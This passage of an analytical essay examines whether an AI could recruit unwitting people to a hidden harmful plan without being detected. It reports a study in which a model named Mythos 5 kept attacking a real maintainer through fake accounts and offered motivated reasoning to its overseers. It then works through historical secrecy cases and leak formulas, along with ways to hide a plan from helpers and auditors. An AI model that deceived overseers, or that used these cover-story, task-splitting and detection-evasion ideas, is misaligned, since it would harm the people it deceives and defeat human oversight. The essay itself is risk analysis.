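It was unclear at first whether Mythos 5 had understood that the maintainer was real, because it had called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the situation with simulated tools and no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

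With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Most of the other models they tested had the same inconsistency to some degree. A system's ability to say correctly that an act would be wrong is therefore poor evidence that it won't do it.

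Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and did so more often than any other model tested. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". This makes lying harder to define, because a person who had talked himself into believing that the maintainer was fictional would not think he was deceiving anyone. The maintainer would have seen the same fake accounts either way, but the difference could matter a great deal to an overseer, who might read the model's reasoning and find a sincere-looking explanation of why no harm was possible.

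Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, though its reasoning usually described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it may behave differently on the real internet. Among Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

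XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. If awareness of the test accounts for much of the change, the newer models' low rates are weak evidence of how they would treat a maintainer they believed was real.

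When Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back from an attack, they mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 stopped short, its reasons were mostly practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if deceiving people had been easier.

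## How large projects have hidden their purpose from their own workers

A short message might keep a machinist from wondering about a single part. A plan that needed a factory would be much harder to explain, because its workers would see one another's tasks for months and talk about them. Premise 3 would then have to hold for everyone in the building. Governments have run projects this large without most of the workers knowing what they were helping to do, and historians now have many of the records.

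### Ways to hide a purpose

Compartmentalisation means giving each worker only the knowledge their task needs. It was a written rule in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the rules put employees in small teams, as far as possible, and barred them from inspecting or discussing other teams' work. Managers divided the blueprints for the plants so that no one person saw much of the whole. They also told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and they spread orders for raw materials among several firms.

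People who know only their own task may still wonder what it is for. A cover story gives them an answer, as the prank show did for the two women in Kuala Lumpur. A project's name can also help hide its purpose. "Manhattan Engineer District" sounded like an Army construction office, and Time's *Atomic Age* called the name "purposely deceptive" once the secret was out. In Chicago, physicists studied nuclear reactions at the "Metallurgical Laboratory."

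An employer can also punish people for asking what a project is for. Someone who has guessed the purpose may then keep quiet, although threats don't make it any harder to guess.

The hidden activity can also resemble a legitimate one that is carried out openly. A cover story about a mine fails if a visitor finds no mining equipment, so real equipment makes the story more believable. The shipping clerk's honest orders would hide an AI's second purpose in the same way.

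### Half a million people and a bomb

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts peak employment at 125,310, in June 1944. But turnover was high, and he estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. If nobody joined twice, at least 350,000 of them had left by then, taking whatever they knew about the work with them.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people on the Manhattan Project knew its purpose. According to the Nuclear Museum, senior physicists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, while construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and knew only what they needed to know. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists across the country. If all of them knew and nobody else did,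 1% to 2% of everyone who took part knew. The true figure could be lower, because some scientists saw only their own part of the work, or higher, because some officers and executives also knew.

The best-known example is the machine operators at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. About 10,000 young women worked the dials of machines that separated uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. Accounts differ on what their employers told them. The National Park Service writes that administrators gave them no clue, while the National Counterintelligence Center writes that officials gave workers at this plant a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product. According to Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940*, former operator Gladys Owens remembered a man in a suit saying on the last day of training, "We can only tell you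 how to do it," and adding that if the enemy got it first, "God help us." Perhaps officials told the false story only to people whose jobs required some explanation.

Several operators recalled co-workers who suddenly disappeared from their jobs, often because they had asked too many questions. Those who stayed did not know what their work was for, yet they ran the machines more efficiently than scientists did, partly because they reported problems to a supervisor, while scientists would have tried to fix them. The arrangement worked because people who understood the machines had reduced the job to watching dials, and because the supervisors were in the building.

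The operators learned what they had been making on 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing. One of them, Ruth Huddleston, was glad at first that her boyfriend would be coming home. When she heard how many people had died, she disliked having played a part. She also said that somebody had to do it, so she might have stayed if she had known. But because the work was secret, neither she nor anyone who would have refused faced that choice.

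Many powerful people did not know the project's purpose either. A security official at DuPont, which built the plutonium plant, recalled in an interview kept by the Nuclear Museum that he helped plan the project's security without knowing it was about a bomb. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said that, as far as he knew, Harry Truman learned of the project only when he became president. Congress paid for the work, though most of its members did not know what it was. When the project needed at least $600 million for one year, officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who arranged for the money to go through without discussion.

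Congressman Albert Engel heard rumours of waste and in February 1945 demanded to inspect the sites. The Secretary of War and a colleague from Engel's committee persuaded him not to object in public, and he toured the sites that May. He had noticed the spending without any worker telling him what it was for.

### What leaked, and to whom

The workers talked a good deal. Investigators handled more than 1,500 leaks of secret information, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most seem to have been accidental. Some were false alarms, as when clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium 235 and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

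The Manhattan Project's worst press leak came in March 1944, when John Raper, a Cleveland Press columnist on holiday, published a story about a mysterious guarded town in New Mexico. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, points out that Raper correctly named the scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and reported tremendous explosions. Raper also repeated gossip that each mechanic had to pass his work to the next before finishing it. Compartmentalisation was meant to protect the secret, but here it suggested that the place was important.

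The neighbours in Raper's story had guessed at chemical weapons, or a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Groves had follow-up stories suppressed, and he considered getting Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Germany and Japan seem to have done nothing with the article, and Wellerstein thinks this shows how much the project depended on luck. The secret was also less closely kept among insiders than its reputation suggests. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites his view that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington.

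The Soviet Union learned far more, mostly from people who needed the information for their work. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, both gave the Soviets detailed accounts of the bomb's design. By one Soviet estimate that Ord cites, spies sent about 10,000 typed pages. Project agents broke up spying at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but they didn't learn about the spies at Los Alamos until late summer 1945.

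David Greenglass, another of these spies, was a machinist at Los Alamos. According to his later testimony, compartmentalisation kept him from knowing what the laboratory was building until his wife told him. She had heard it from Julius Rosenberg, who was gathering information for the Soviets.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany had stopped mentioning fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that makes a bomb possible. He correctly inferred, without help from a spy, that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, according to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*. Ord describes a similar Soviet inference from missing names in the journals, but dates it to 1940.

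The physicists' complete silence gave away their secret, although nobody had broken a rule or talked to Flerov. American censors recognised the same danger in newspapers, and advised the project to let local papers print some news about the big sites because a complete blackout would attract more attention. An omission gave away information again after the war, when the US government cut one revealing sentence from the second release of its official report on the bomb. The Soviets found the sentence by comparing the two versions line by line.

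### Crypto AG: a real company with secret owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold more than 120 countries cipher machines, which scramble messages so that outsiders can't read them. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped them hide their ownership. The agencies then arranged for many of the machines to have weaknesses that let American and German codebreakers read the customers' messages.

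The company's ordinary business hid its intelligence purpose. Its staff designed, built and sold working cipher machines, but two foreign governments could read the messages customers sent with them. The company employed about 250 people by the mid-1970s. Only one board member knew about the CIA's involvement at the time of the purchase, and a few other people learned of it later.

Salesmen and assemblers had no reason to suspect anything, but the engineers did, because their job was to understand ciphers. Peter Frutiger, who led the company's research, worked out that it was cooperating with intelligence agencies. He also fixed weaknesses in machines that Syria had bought, and the company dismissed him in 1977. A year later it hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom American codebreakers considered too bright to stay ignorant. She designed a cipher so strong that managers had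 to withdraw it after the factory had built about 50 machines. The agencies then relied partly on a respected Swedish mathematician who knew the secret and whose reputation helped get flawed designs past the staff.

Customers were suspicious as well. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He couldn't tell his interrogators about the secret owners because he didn't know they existed. After his release he began to ask questions and told journalists what he suspected. The BND sold its share in 1993, partly because it feared exposure, but the CIA kept the company until 2018, and many governments went on buying its machines.

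Proof came in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on the CIA's secret internal history of the operation. By then the company had been broken up and sold. Bühler and the engineers had been right for decades, but they had only suspicions, which the owners could deny.

### Project Azorian: a submarine disguised as a mining venture

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, in water about three miles deep. The United States found the wreck, which the Soviet navy had not been able to find. The CIA decided to lift it from the seabed in an operation called Project Azorian.

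The CIA needed a specially built ship to raise the sunken submarine, and it couldn't hide such a ship, so it invented a different purpose for it. The billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name to the Hughes Glomar Explorer, which was supposedly built to collect lumps of metal ore from the ocean floor. The story was plausible because real companies were interested in doing this, and Hughes was rich, secretive and eccentric enough to try it first. The crew could bring a submarine up through a large well in the ship's hull without anyone outside seeing it.

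In the summer of 1974, Soviet ships watched the recovery for about two weeks, sometimes from very close by. The crew told them they were testing deep-sea mining equipment. The operation looked like mining from the outside, and the Soviets didn't interfere. Most of the section the crew was lifting broke off and fell back, but they recovered part of the submarine.

The ship carried 178 people during the recovery. The men who handled the wreck clearly knew what it was, as did the engineers who designed a claw to fit a submarine. There is no reliable public count of the people ashore who knew, but there must have been at least hundreds. Shipyard workers could build the hull without being told its purpose, since a mining ship and a ship for lifting a submarine both need to raise heavy loads from deep water.

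The secret came out after thieves broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles in June 1974. The CIA feared that they had taken a document describing the project and warned the FBI, which told the local police, and reporters heard about it. The Los Angeles Times published an inaccurate version in February 1975. The CIA's director persuaded other editors to wait, but the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story in March, and the government gave up its plan to go back for the rest of the submarine. The thieves may never have had the document, in which case the CIA's attempt to protect the secret did more damage than the burglary.

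### Where the secrets got out

| | Manhattan Project | Crypto AG | Project Azorian |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | About 485,000 by August 1945 | About 250 staff in the mid-1970s | 178 on the ship, many more ashore |
| People who knew | No count; perhaps a few per cent | One board member at first, a few people later | No count; hundreds at least |
| How long it held | About 3 years from the US public, much less from the Soviets | 50 years until proof, about 22 until a salesman spoke out | More than 5 years |
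| Who was deceived | Most workers and most of Congress | Most staff, and the customers | The Soviet navy and the mining industry |
| What exposed it | Spies, a gap in journals, then Truman's announcement | Suspicious staff and customers, then a CIA history | A burglary, then police and reporters |

The workers at Oak Ridge who were unaware of the bomb did not expose it. They and others leaked many fragments of information, but a fragment is useful only to someone who can tell what it is part of. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall did far more damage because they understood what they were passing on. In Project Azorian, people who knew part of the secret spread it while trying to contain it.

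Crypto AG's engineers are the exception, and their case suggests a limit on premise 3. An Oak Ridge operator could do her job perfectly without knowing anything about uranium. But engineers who design ciphers have to look for weaknesses, and the weaknesses were what Crypto AG was hiding. An AI could therefore hide its purpose more easily from a machinist than from a scientist who has to understand what she is making. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument, in which the AI gets help from a couple of people with access to a laboratory. These helpers might learn little if the AI reduced their work to simple steps, but they could find out what the work was for if they had to solve problems along the way.

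Outsiders found traces that had little to do with what the workers knew. Flerov noticed that papers had stopped appearing, Engel noticed the spending, and Raper noticed fences, guards and explosions. Better compartmentalisation would not have hidden any of these, and the fences and guards were themselves there to protect the secret.

### What an AI would lack, and whom it could do without

An AI running a secret project would start without most of the advantages that these governments had. Groves had the Army, undercover agents, the Espionage Act, and censors who could stop a newspaper story. His workers also had their own reasons to keep quiet. FAS reports that the project's official history gave the main ones as "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the wish to surprise the enemy. An AI that is only a customer with an email account couldn't appeal to any of this. It could dismiss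 an employee who asked too many questions, but she could then talk to a reporter.

The Crypto AG case weakens the part of this objection about wartime loyalty. The company's staff worked in peacetime, in a neutral country, for ordinary salaries, and most did not know they were helping the CIA. Employees of ordinary companies also routinely sign confidentiality agreements without suspecting a crime. But Crypto's owners still needed money, lawyers and a few trusted insiders who could overrule an engineer when she came close to discovering the secret, and an AI without human allies would have no such insiders.

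The managers on site also did work that a remote AI might find difficult. When the first magnets at Oak Ridge broke down, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in its cooling system. An AI whose workers didn't know what the machine was for would have to find such a fault through their photographs and answers, and they might not think to mention the dirt. A superintelligence could ask very good questions, but the workers would also learn something from a long list of precise questions about a supposedly simple machine.

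A superintelligent AI might hide a plan more easily than these projects did because it could do without the people they had to inform. Groves had to tell physicists about the bomb because he needed them to design it, and two of them, including Klaus Fuchs, gave the design away. The CIA needed someone at Crypto AG to know which ciphers to weaken. An AI that could do the science, planning and coordination itself might not have to tell anyone the whole plan, so there would be no one who knew it for others to recruit or question.

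An AI that did all the thinking itself would also avoid a problem that the Manhattan Project's physicists complained about. One of them, Leo Szilard, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Nobody put two and two together, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". The AI could combine findings from different workers, as long as the workers reported them.

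This differs from every case in the table, but the difference depends on how much the AI can do without human experts. If it needs a human chemist to solve a problem, it has to tell her enough to solve it, which is the same difficulty Groves had. Karnofsky's large population of human-level AIs could also replace the physicists, since the copies could divide the research among themselves.

In either case, the AI would probably need some record of a long project, and that record would be on someone's computers. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret from customers for decades, but a history written by one of them finally proved it. A laboratory can at least try to read an AI's notes, which gives it an advantage over Fuchs's superiors, who couldn't read his mind.

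The comparison also depends on the size of the plan. The Manhattan Project had so many workers to keep ignorant mainly because it had enormous plants to build and run. A plan that needs a similar amount of physical work will leave the same kinds of traces, whether a person or an AI is in charge. Yudkowsky's single laboratory errand would need no guards, badges or censors, and we can learn little from the history of large projects about whether it would stay secret.

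### The secrets missing from the record

Historians can study these three projects only because the secrets came out. If the CIA's history of Crypto AG had stayed secret, the company would appear in books as the subject of an old rumour. The historical record therefore makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because it leaves out the ones that nobody discovered.

Small failures are missing as well, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. An accountant who queried an odd invoice might end a secret scheme in its first month, before there was anything worth writing about. The three projects in the table became famous partly because they lasted so long and grew so large. Anyone who judged from famous cases alone would conclude that secret projects usually manage to hide their purpose from their workers for years.

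Nobody knows how many cases are missing on either side, so we can't assume the biases cancel out. Three successes, or even thirty, can't establish how often such projects succeed, or how often an AI would. But they do prove that a project can hide its purpose from a large majority of its workers for years, in peace as well as in war, which rules out the claim that some worker always figures it out.

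Official records from the time can also be wrong about whether a secret is safe. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes a page of the Manhattan Project's internal history, written in 1944, that credits prompt investigation with preventing any substantial loss of information. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos that August, and Theodore Hall gave the Soviets a description of the bomb in October.

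## Whether anyone would notice

Workers who don't know what a project is for can still give it away, and so can people who have never heard of it. Premise 4 is that nobody else works out the purpose in time to stop the plan. That could turn out to be false in four main ways:

- Someone who knows the purpose tells.
- Someone who doesn't know it grows suspicious and reports something odd.
- An outsider notices a trace, such as a payment, an order or a gap in the records.
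- The plan fails where people can see it.

If an AI has a machinist make a part for a machine that will hurt people, several things could expose the plan. A human accomplice, if there is one, may confess. The machinist may mention the strange drawing to a friend in the police, or a bank clerk may ask why a company with no staff is buying metal parts. The machine may also catch fire during a test, leaving investigators with a part that nobody can explain.

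An AI that does all the planning itself may have no accomplices who could confess, but a bank's checks or an accident such as a fire could still expose the plan. A cover story deceives only the people who hear it, so a bank's software may flag an odd transfer even if the machinist believes the story about the water pump.

People can easily misread a failure. If a water filter designed by an AI makes people ill, engineers will look for a design flaw and find one, but they may never ask whether the AI put it there on purpose.

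Anyone who notices something suspicious also has to convince someone with the power to act while there is still time for it to help. UK AISI's staff took three days to discover what Mythos 5 was doing to outsiders, and a faster plan could have been finished by then.

### A formula for "somebody would have talked"

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, quantified the common objection that large conspiracies always leak. He wanted to show, for example, that NASA could not have faked the Moon landings and kept it quiet. His model covers only leaks by people inside the plot, whether deliberate or accidental.

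Suppose N people know the secret, and each has a chance p of leaking it in any given year. The chance that they all keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that they arrive at random, like cars at a traffic light. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then:

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

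Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals that had already come out:

- The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept PRISM, a programme of mass internet surveillance, secret until Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service deceived Black men in Alabama about their syphilis and left it untreated. The press exposed it in 1972.
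- The FBI's crime laboratory used unscientific tests that helped convict innocent people, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed in 1998.

He assumed that, by the time each secret was exposed, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%. From that he calculated p, the chance that any one person would expose the secret in a given year. For PRISM, which involved 30,000 people and stayed secret for six years, p is about 4 in a million. That was the lowest of his three values, and he used it throughout to be generous to the conspirators.

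Under the formula, a plot known to 1,000 people has about a 4% chance of exposure over ten years, and one known to 100,000 has about a 96% chance. Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, so the chance of a Moon hoax being exposed passes 95% in less than four years. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculates that a plot of 100 people would have only about a 4% chance of exposure over a century, and would take about 7,300 years to reach 95%. So even if the model is right, a small group has little risk of exposure.

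A reader found a mistake in the mathematics within three days. Grimes had also modelled plots whose members die or disappear, and in his graphs the chance that these secrets were already out eventually fell. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the mistake by adding up the leak rate over time (an integral) instead of multiplying the latest rate by t. The formula above, for a constant number of people, did not need correcting.

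The correction leaves another problem in the formula. Grimes uses a probability as if it were a yearly rate, and a probability can't be higher than 1, so the formula would give even a secret known to everyone on Earth a 37% chance of lasting a year. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counts in weeks, which removes most of the problem. In that version, a plot of more than three million people reaches a 95% chance of exposure in 14 weeks, whereas in the yearly version no plot of any size could reach 95% in under three years. For plots of a few thousand people or fewer, the difference hardly matters.

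### Leaks that nobody acted on

The value of p is much less well supported than the formula. Martin Robbins, another commenter on the journal's website, objected that nobody could get a general value from three cases, especially when the FBI case gives a figure about 60 times higher than the other two.

Two errors also push Grimes's estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. All three secrets he used came out, which makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. But he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing about PRISM, which makes people look better at it. If only 300 knew, the same arithmetic gives a p 100 times higher.

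In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the fullest critique of the model, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes counted Tuskegee from 1947, when doctors had penicillin and withheld it, although the deception began in 1932. Hagen is right about the date, but he goes too far in arguing that this one 40-year secret shows that no valid analysis could dismiss a plot of similar size and age. With Grimes's own numbers, a plot of 6,700 people has about a one in three chance of lasting 40 years, so a single case is not very surprising.

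Hagen more usefully criticizes the assumption that any leak is enough to expose a plot. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Reporters covered the story and Congress got involved, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information before Snowden did. Snowden was much harder to dismiss because he had documents to prove what he said.

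The other two cases show the same delay. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, which they ignored. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Its researchers had been publishing their results in medical journals all along.

A machinist who reported a strange order would be in a weaker position than any of these people. Whitehurst understood forensic science and could explain what was wrong, while the machinist would have only a drawing, an address and a suspicion.

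### When nobody knows the secret

Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of a deception towards N. For Karnofsky's human allies, N might be in the hundreds. For the machinist whose customer is secretly an AI, N is zero because no person knows the purpose.

If a plan has no human insiders, N = 0 and the formula gives a zero chance of exposure, however long the plan runs. This doesn't show that the plan would be safe from discovery, because the model covers only exposure by insiders. Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, and he did not count people who had noticed something without understanding it.

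There is no reason to think that p fits a machine, because it comes from employees with consciences, careers and friends at newspapers. This counts against the argument that N should be at least 1 because the AI itself knows the plan.

A rough repair is to add the people who don't know. Let M be the number of unwitting participants and q the chance that each reports something odd in a given year. Let r be the chance that someone with the power to stop the plan believes a report and acts on it. On average there will be M × q × r effective reports a year. If they arrive at random, the chance of exposure after t years is roughly:

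1 − exp(−tMqr)

Nobody has measured q or r for a hidden AI plan, so the values in this table are invented: each helper has a 1% chance per year of reporting something, and each report has a 5% chance of leading to action. The plan takes three years.

| Unwitting participants | Chance of exposure | The same, if half of all cover stories are flawless |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 26% | 23% |
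| 2,000 | 95% | 50% |

The middle column assumes that the helpers' suspicions are independent, which is doubtful because they may all have heard the same story. The last column assumes that half of all cover stories fool everyone and that q doubles for the other half. The average helper is as suspicious as before, but 2,000 helpers now expose the plan only half the time, because adding helpers doesn't make exposure more likely when the story fools everyone.

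A lack of independence between helpers can also make detection more likely. Helpers who work in the same building share their suspicions, and a tenth complaint about the same customer is more believable than the first. An AI that hires strangers in ten different cities avoids much of this risk, unless their complaints all reach the same website or bank.

The formula also helps to test Krook's idea that an AI could split a plan into many harmless-looking tasks. If ten times as many people are each a tenth as likely to report anything, the risk stays the same. Splitting helps the AI only if each person's chance of reporting falls by a larger factor than the number of people rises. A machinist given an ordinary drawing probably has very little suspicion to begin with, so dividing his job among ten people might only create more payments and parcels.

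A yearly chance of reporting doesn't suit a single errand, because the helper may think about the job for an afternoon and then forget it. If q is instead the chance of a report per errand, the same invented numbers give one errand about a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to action. Such a low chance makes it hard to rebut Yudkowsky's version of the argument by saying that the helper would expose the plan.

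The chance that a report is believed, r, depends heavily on containment. If 1.2 billion people use a chatbot every week and one in 100,000 reports something odd, the company gets 12,000 reports a week. Nearly all will have innocent explanations, and a true one about a strange metal part would not stand out. If the AI were supposed to be in a sealed room, and that raised r to 50%, then 200 helpers would expose the plan about 95% of the time instead of 26%. With two helpers, the chance of exposure would still be only 3%.

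Delays in investigating reports help the AI. If the authorities need a year to look into a report, only reports from the first two years of a three-year plan can help, and the chance of getting one in time from 200 helpers drops from 26% to 18%. A year is a reasonable guess, given how long Whitehurst's superiors ignored him.

The formula leaves out traces and visible failures. Suppose, again with an invented number, that auditors have a 5% chance per year of finding the payments and stopping the plan. For a plan with two helpers, the three-year risk of exposure rises from 0.3% to about 14%, almost all of it from the auditors. A laboratory worried about small plans therefore has more to gain from examining records than from waiting for a helper to speak up.

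### A month of posting parcels

Criminals already do some of this with unwitting helpers. In a reshipping scam, they buy phones and cameras with stolen card details and have the shops deliver them to someone who answered an advertisement for work at home. The helper, who believes the employer is a shipping company, opens the parcels, photographs the contents, attaches new labels and posts them abroad, mostly to the Moscow area.

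*Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) studied records from seven of these operations, with help from the FBI and the US postal inspection service. A helper typically worked for about 30 days after the first parcel arrived. Just before the first payday, the operators stopped replying and deleted the account, which was the helper's only way to contact them. One helper asked on the second day when the pay would come, and asked again on days 30 and 35. On day 35 the operator said to post all the remaining parcels first. The helper asked again on day 36 and got no answer.

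So the operators usually chose to stop after a month, and the cover story might have kept working for longer. Many people received parcels of expensive electronics in strangers' names, posted them to Russia, and were still mainly worried about their wages. But the study does not report how many people quit early or went to the police, so we can't get a value for q from it.

The largest operation used 881 helpers to move 5,996 parcels in nine months. If each helper worked for a month, their combined work would total only about 72 years. With the invented values from the table, the chance of exposure would be under 4%, so replacing people quickly seems to be a good way to keep a secret.

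That calculation is weak because people can still talk after they leave. By the end, each of these helpers had a serious grievance, and investigators had visited some of them to explain it. Yet some operations ran for nine months to a year or more. Several were still running when Hao and colleagues submitted their paper, although federal investigators already knew about them. The operators had worked through websites and hidden their identities, so discovery alone did not stop them, though it might stop an AI running on a laboratory's own computers.

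An AI with enough money would have good reason to pay its helpers. Paying them would remove the grievance and might keep them working well past a month, but it would leave a record of every payment. People who stay longer also have more time to compare explanations, which is how some money mules catch on.

Traces caused problems for the scammers even when the helpers believed them. The scammers had bought some of their postage labels with stolen cards, and post office clerks began routinely asking helpers where the labels came from. Weeks of odd parcels had not made the helpers suspicious of the company, but these questions did. The operators responded by banning the labels and threatening customers who used them with fines of up to $1,000.

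Hao and colleagues suggest other signs that a shipping company could look for without any help from the person posting the parcel:

- Someone in another country checks a parcel's progress online more often than the sender or the recipient does.
- One account pays for labels that many unrelated people use.
- Parcels from many senders keep going to the same few addresses.

Each of these has innocent explanations, so the researchers propose combining them to choose which parcels to inspect. Dividing a job among strangers doesn't hide it completely, because the parcels still have to end up somewhere, even if the senders know nothing about each other.

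An AI could learn from such checks, as the scammers did. It could use different addresses and pay from several accounts, but it would need someone to collect the post at each new address and a name that a bank would accept for each new account.

### If the hiding were perfect

In the covert phase of Bostrom's scenario, the AI also hides its aims from its makers. He uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when it stops pretending. Until then, a dangerous AI and a safe one would both pass the laboratory's tests.

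Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)*, accepts that an AI could hide both its aims and its abilities, but objects that no amount of testing could then rule out a treacherous turn. On this view, we may already have built a dangerous AI and have no way to tell. Danaher thinks Bostrom, who reasons with probabilities, would probably want to discount the danger after enough reassuring evidence, but he cannot find that qualification in Bostrom's chapter.

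How much we can learn from clean test results depends heavily on whether a misaligned AI can hide perfectly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned and hiding it. If it would pass every test as reliably as a safe AI, the chance is still 10% after 1,000 clean results. If it would give itself away in one test out of 1,000, the chance falls to about 4%. If it would slip once in 100 tests, the chance falls to about 1 in 200,000. These numbers are invented too, and they assume that each test gives the AI a fresh opportunity to slip, so a thousand versions of the same question would count for much less.

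Danaher's objection is therefore fair against anyone who treats good behaviour as no evidence of safety, or even as a sign of cunning. But it doesn't prove that perfect hiding is impossible. An AI could be dangerous without our being able to show it, and the tests would then be useless, however unwelcome that would be.

A plan that uses people requires actions outside the AI, and these can leave records. To get a metal part, for example, the AI has to send a drawing, pay for the work and have someone collect the parcel. Even if it hides the purpose from everyone involved, it may still leave an order that no manager approved or a payment that matches no project. Investigators can search for these records. Finding none is some evidence against an active plan, and the more likely the search was to find one, the stronger that evidence is. An AI that is still waiting to act would leave no such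 records, but it would not have recruited anyone yet.

The shipping clerk's case is harder to detect, because her company has a reason to want every order she places. The only sign of the AI's plan might be a slight preference for one supplier over many months, and an auditor would need to know roughly which preference to look for. An audit that found nothing would therefore be weak evidence that no plan existed.

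## How much superhuman intelligence would add

All the evidence on recruitment, deception and secrecy comes from people and from AI systems that are not superintelligent. What we can infer about a superintelligence from a weaker system's failure depends on what caused that failure.

Failures caused by bad planning, such as Luna's lost attendance policy, are almost no evidence of what would stop a superintelligence. Obstacles outside the system, such as the handwritten signature on Luna's lease, are better evidence because a landlord would want one from a superintelligence too, although a better planner might find a landlord who didn't.

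Successes can be extended to a superintelligence more easily, but only if people would treat it the same way. The applicants who wanted to work for Luna had no reason to fear it. If a laboratory announced a superintelligence, its own staff and many banks and police forces would probably be on their guard.

### What extra intelligence could change

Speed would mostly support premise 4, that nobody works out the purpose in time. An AI that thought as fast as Vinge's prisoner could send a carefully prepared answer to a bank's query, or to a worried helper, within seconds. But it couldn't make the post arrive sooner. If a plan takes 30 days of thinking and 30 days of machining, delivery and waiting, instant thought would halve its length but leave the 30 days in which outsiders can see something.

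Many coordinated copies of the AI would help with premises 2 and 3, on recruiting people and keeping them ignorant. Each helper could have her own copy that always remembered what it had told her, and the copies could warn each other when a cover story began to fail. But the copies would also share every weakness. For example, the trick that made the agent Cass give away its passwords would probably work on all of Cass's copies.

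An AI that tailored its approach to each person would support the same two premises. If it had read a workshop's accounts, it could offer the owner work in a quiet month and describe the part as a spare for a machine the owner already services.

Needing fewer helpers would directly strengthen premise 4, but it is the most speculative advantage because the AI would have to replace human experts and most of their experiments with its own reasoning.

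Restraint may matter even more for premise 4. A fraudster with debts has to act soon, while a patient AI could consider a hundred plans, estimate the risk of detection for each, and attempt only the safest or none at all. Investigators would then see few failed attempts, but that should not reassure us much.

But the plan that looks safest is likely to be riskier than it looks. Suppose all hundred plans carry a 30% risk, but the AI's estimates range from 10% to 50%. It will choose a plan that it wrongly believes carries a 10% risk. A superintelligence would know about this problem, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse, and its estimates would be better. Still, some facts it needs, such as whether a certain clerk reads the invoices, may not be in any file. To find out, it would have to test the clerk, who might notice.

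Restraint also has disadvantages for the AI. If it never tries a plan because the laboratory would probably catch it, the plan does no harm, so good detection can protect people without ever catching anything. The longer the AI waits, the more likely engineers are to retrain or replace it.

### Cats, emus and people

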